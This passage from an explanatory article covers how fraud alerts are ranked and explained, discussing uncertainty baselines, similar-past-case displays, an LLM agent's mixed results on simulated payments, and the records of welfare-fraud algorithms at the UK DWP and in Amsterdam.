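For alerts with a threshold of 0.5, this baseline ranks cases in the same order as the fraud score. With a lower threshold, it can misrank alerts unless someone adjusts it. Alert D has a 30% probability of fraud and so a 70% probability of being legitimate. Software that uses the larger number would rank D, at 70%, as a more certain alert than C, at 62%. Fraud teams often use low thresholds, so they should rank by the fraud score.

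Newer methods run several models, or one model several times with random changes, and measure how much the answers differ. Paul Jaeger and colleagues found in a broad 2023 comparison on image classifiers that the simple baseline performed best overall. In the spam study described earlier, plain uncertainty also beat the SHAP-based method for two of the three classifiers.

Disagreement between models can still help investigators decide which alerts to examine first. If five models all give a claim a score of 0.62, adding more models of the same kind probably won't show whether the alert is correct. If their scores for another claim range from 0.2 to 0.95 and average 0.62, the models may have been trained on too few similar claims. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but the insurer would learn more from investigating the second claim because the result could be used to correct the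 models.

### Similar past cases

Past cases can add information beyond the score because investigators already know how they turned out. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) proposes showing an analyst the past cases most like the new alert. Each case appears as a point on a chart, coloured by its true outcome, with more similar cases closer to the alert. An alert surrounded by false positives is probably a false positive too.

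They compared several measures of similarity, including the distance between the original features and the distance between SHAP values. Two payments with almost the same features can fall on opposite sides of a rule such as "amount over $10,000", so the model may treat them very differently. Their SHAP values would then differ too.

To estimate how much the charts could help, Weerts and colleagues simulated a user who gives closer cases more weight. The user's estimate of the probability of fraud for alert $i$ is

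$$c_i=\frac{\sum_j \mathbf{1}\{y_j=1\}/d_{ij}}{\sum_j 1/d_{ij}},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance to past case $j$, and the upper sum counts only the frauds. If the nearest cases are a fraud at distance 1 and two legitimate cases at distances 2 and 4, the estimate is 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57%.

This estimate mostly ranked the alerts better than the model's score across different numbers of neighbours on three of the four datasets, including real fraud data from a Dutch bank. It did worse on the Adult census data. SHAP distance worked best on every dataset except one about customers leaving a company. On the fraud data, the simulated user typically needed about 20 past cases to beat the score. With three cases, an unweighted share can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, which is too coarse for most decisions.

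The simulated user is in effect a second model, a nearest-neighbour classifier, so the experiment shows what information the past cases hold but not whether people can use it. Four fraud analysts at Rabobank tried the tool and rated its usefulness 5.64 out of 7 on average. That is weak evidence, because the analysts in the payment studies also felt better informed by explanations that did not improve their decisions.

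SHAP distance also misses any differences between alerts that the first model misses. In the clinic example, where all the alerts have identical SHAP values, only distances based on the original features would place a new alert from a specialist clinic near earlier alerts from such clinics. An insurer could show the nearest neighbours by each measure. It should calculate the neighbours' SHAP values with a model that was not trained on those cases, for the reason given earlier for second models. Weerts and colleagues, however, included training cases among the neighbours.

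The examples people see can affect whether they notice errors. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) showed 98 people handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script they did not know. Each digit came with a classifier's prediction and three examples of the predicted digit, and half of the 36 predictions were wrong. One group saw the examples closest to the digit shown, while the other saw examples whose most important parts were typical of the predicted digit.

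| | Closest examples | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 65% | 70% |
| Incorrect judgments | 21% | 17% |
| Rating of wrong predictions (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rating of correct predictions (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Seconds per digit | 15.7 | 12.9 |

Typical examples made people more doubtful of wrong predictions without making them doubt correct ones. This is probably because the closest examples of the wrong digit are unusual ones that happen to resemble the case, so they make the mistake look reasonable. That could also explain why similar examples made people rate the classifier's mistakes as slightly more correct in the earlier study of handwritten digits.

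An insurer could try this by showing typical confirmed frauds next to an alert. The benefit may be smaller for claims than for digits, because people can compare digits' shapes at a glance but have to read a table of features line by line. Ford and Keane did not test a group without examples, so their study shows only that one choice of examples was better than another.

### New evidence and AI investigators

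Evidence from outside the model's data can help even when the score is right for every combination of features. One source of such evidence is the network of accounts around a payment. Sharma tested this on PaySim, a dataset of 6.4 million simulated mobile payments, 0.13% of them fraudulent.

The test first required removing the sender's balances, which made fraud unrealistically easy to detect. In 99.45% of the frauds, the change in the sender's balance matched the payment amount to within one unit of currency, compared with 21.3% of legitimate payments. Sharma attributes this difference to the simulator. A gradient boosting model reached an average precision of 0.998 with the balances and 0.768 without them. Average precision summarises precision across all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect ranking. Arslan and colleagues' near-perfect PaySim scores may depend on the same flaw in the data.

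Network features, such as how many accounts had sent money to the recipient, did not improve the overall ranking of payments, but they did help with a type of fraud that Sharma added to the data. Sharma invented 40 fraud rings of five accounts each. The model with network features caught all 39 of the rings' payments in the test data, and the model without them caught 30. Payments from the same ring appeared in both the training and test data, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would find a new ring.

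Sharma then gave uncertain cases to an AI agent, a language model that could look up evidence before reaching a verdict. It had four sources:

- the details of the payment
- the classifier's score and its five largest SHAP values
- the network around the accounts
- the distances to the two nearest known frauds and the two nearest known legitimate payments

The test covered 30 frauds and 30 legitimate payments with scores between 0.2 and 0.8. The agent was right in 39 of the 60 cases, while labelling every score of 0.5 or more as fraud was right in 43. The agent disagreed with this rule in eight cases and was wrong in six, although it often gave a coherent written reason. Sharma concludes that a plausible rationale "is not evidence of a better decision".

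Sixty cases are too few to show that the agent was worse than the score. If each of its eight overrides had been a coin toss, at least six would still have been wrong about one time in seven. The agent used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024 that is well behind today's best, so a stronger model might do better. The result is still a reason for a team to check an agent's verdicts against outcomes before trusting its written explanations.

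In all eight overrides, the classifier's score favoured fraud, but the agent chose "not fraud" because the nearest legitimate payment was closer than the nearest fraud. In one case, the score was 0.677 and the recipient had received money from nine different senders. The agent dismissed the alert because the nearest legitimate payment was at a distance of 0.014 and the nearest fraud at 0.072, but the payment was fraudulent. This comparison resembles the "trust score" of Jiang and colleagues, which Weerts and colleagues describe as the distance to the nearest other class divided by the distance to the predicted class. Here the trust score would be 0.19, which wrongly suggests that the classifier made an error.

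Two neighbours from each group are far fewer than the about 20 neighbours the simulated user needed on the Dutch bank's data. Searching the two groups separately also hides how common each outcome is among similar payments. If the agent had seen, for example, that 12 of the 20 most similar payments were frauds, it would have had better grounds for a decision.

The balanced sample also has a much larger share of frauds than a real queue. In a similar band of scores, only 184 of 103,165 test payments were frauds, so accuracy alone would be a poor measure of an agent's performance. Test results also need to include how many frauds the agent dismisses.

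Sharma also tried sending a case to a person whenever the agent contradicted a score of at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. This rule picked out two cases, and the agent was wrong in both. But Sharma devised the rule after seeing the results for the same 60 cases. The agent was right in only 67% of the remaining 58. The agent could also have referred cases to a person on its own, but it never did.

### How public flags have held up

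Governments have used similar systems to decide whose benefits to check. Three cases show how hard it can be to predict how many flags will be right.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used an algorithm to flag housing benefit claims for fraud and error. In the pilot, two thirds of the high-risk cases that officials reviewed had the wrong amount of benefit, according to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). But over three years of real use, two thirds of the flagged claims were legitimate, the Guardian reported. More than 200,000 people faced an unnecessary investigation, and officials spent about £4.4 million on checks that saved no money. That is at most £22 per person, excluding the burden on the people investigated.

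Amsterdam planned to use a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* uses data from the city to examine the model. Smart Check used 15 features and was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that shows how much each feature adds to the score. The city could therefore explain its flags more directly than by applying SHAP to a complex model.

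In a test of the first version, 60% of the flags on Dutch applicants and 67% of those on non-Dutch applicants were right. These figures are high partly because so many applications in the test were worth investigating. The published error rates imply about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the others were. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. If 7% of the Dutch applications had been worth investigating, the same error rates would have meant that about 11% of the flags on Dutch applicants were right.

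The test also shows that high precision does not mean mistakes are spread fairly. Flags on non-Dutch applicants were right more often, but the model flagged many more of them, so it wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants, compared with 13.7% of Dutch ones. The city reweighted the training cases to even out these rates, then piloted the new version on real applications in 2023.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more applications than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding the ones that needed investigation. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. The city ended the project in November 2023. An account on openresearch.amsterdam reports instead that the model appeared to work better than the old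 method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

The more critical account is better supported, because Lighthouse Reports had the city run its tests on the pilot data. But Lighthouse Reports also says that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the two could not be compared directly, which weakens the conclusions of both accounts. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold of 0.56 was too low for real applications. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, so the scores were probably too high for a population where far fewer were. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but it would not have fixed the bias.

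The third case is a DWP model that flags requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for people of working age. The reviewers don't see an explanation or a score. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), they receive a mix of high-risk and control cases without knowing that a model sent them. This prevents them from relying too much on the model, but it also gives them no hint about where to look. The control cases include requests that the model rated as low risk, so DWP can estimate how many frauds the model misses.

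DWP reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample, but the figure is hard to interpret. The sample combines equal numbers of high-risk and low-risk requests. If DWP gave them equal weight, the sample's fraud rate would be at least half the high-risk rate, so the ratio could not exceed 2. DWP may have reweighted the sample to match all requests. Even then, the ratio does not show the actual fraud rates, which could be 6% compared with 2%, or 60% compared with 21%.

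In a letter to Parliament, DWP put the savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected after the model flagged them, or under £715 per rejected request. The median delay for legitimate requests was one day.

DWP also compared how often flags were right in different groups. The model flagged claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but flags on the older group were only 0.58 times as likely to be right. It flagged couples at 0.83 times the rate of single people, and flags on couples were only 0.24 times as likely to be right. If 40% of the flags on single people were right, fewer than 10% of those on couples would be. DWP counts the result for couples as a good outcome because both ratios are below 1, but the model probably overestimates their risk, and reviewers could save time by examining their requests later.
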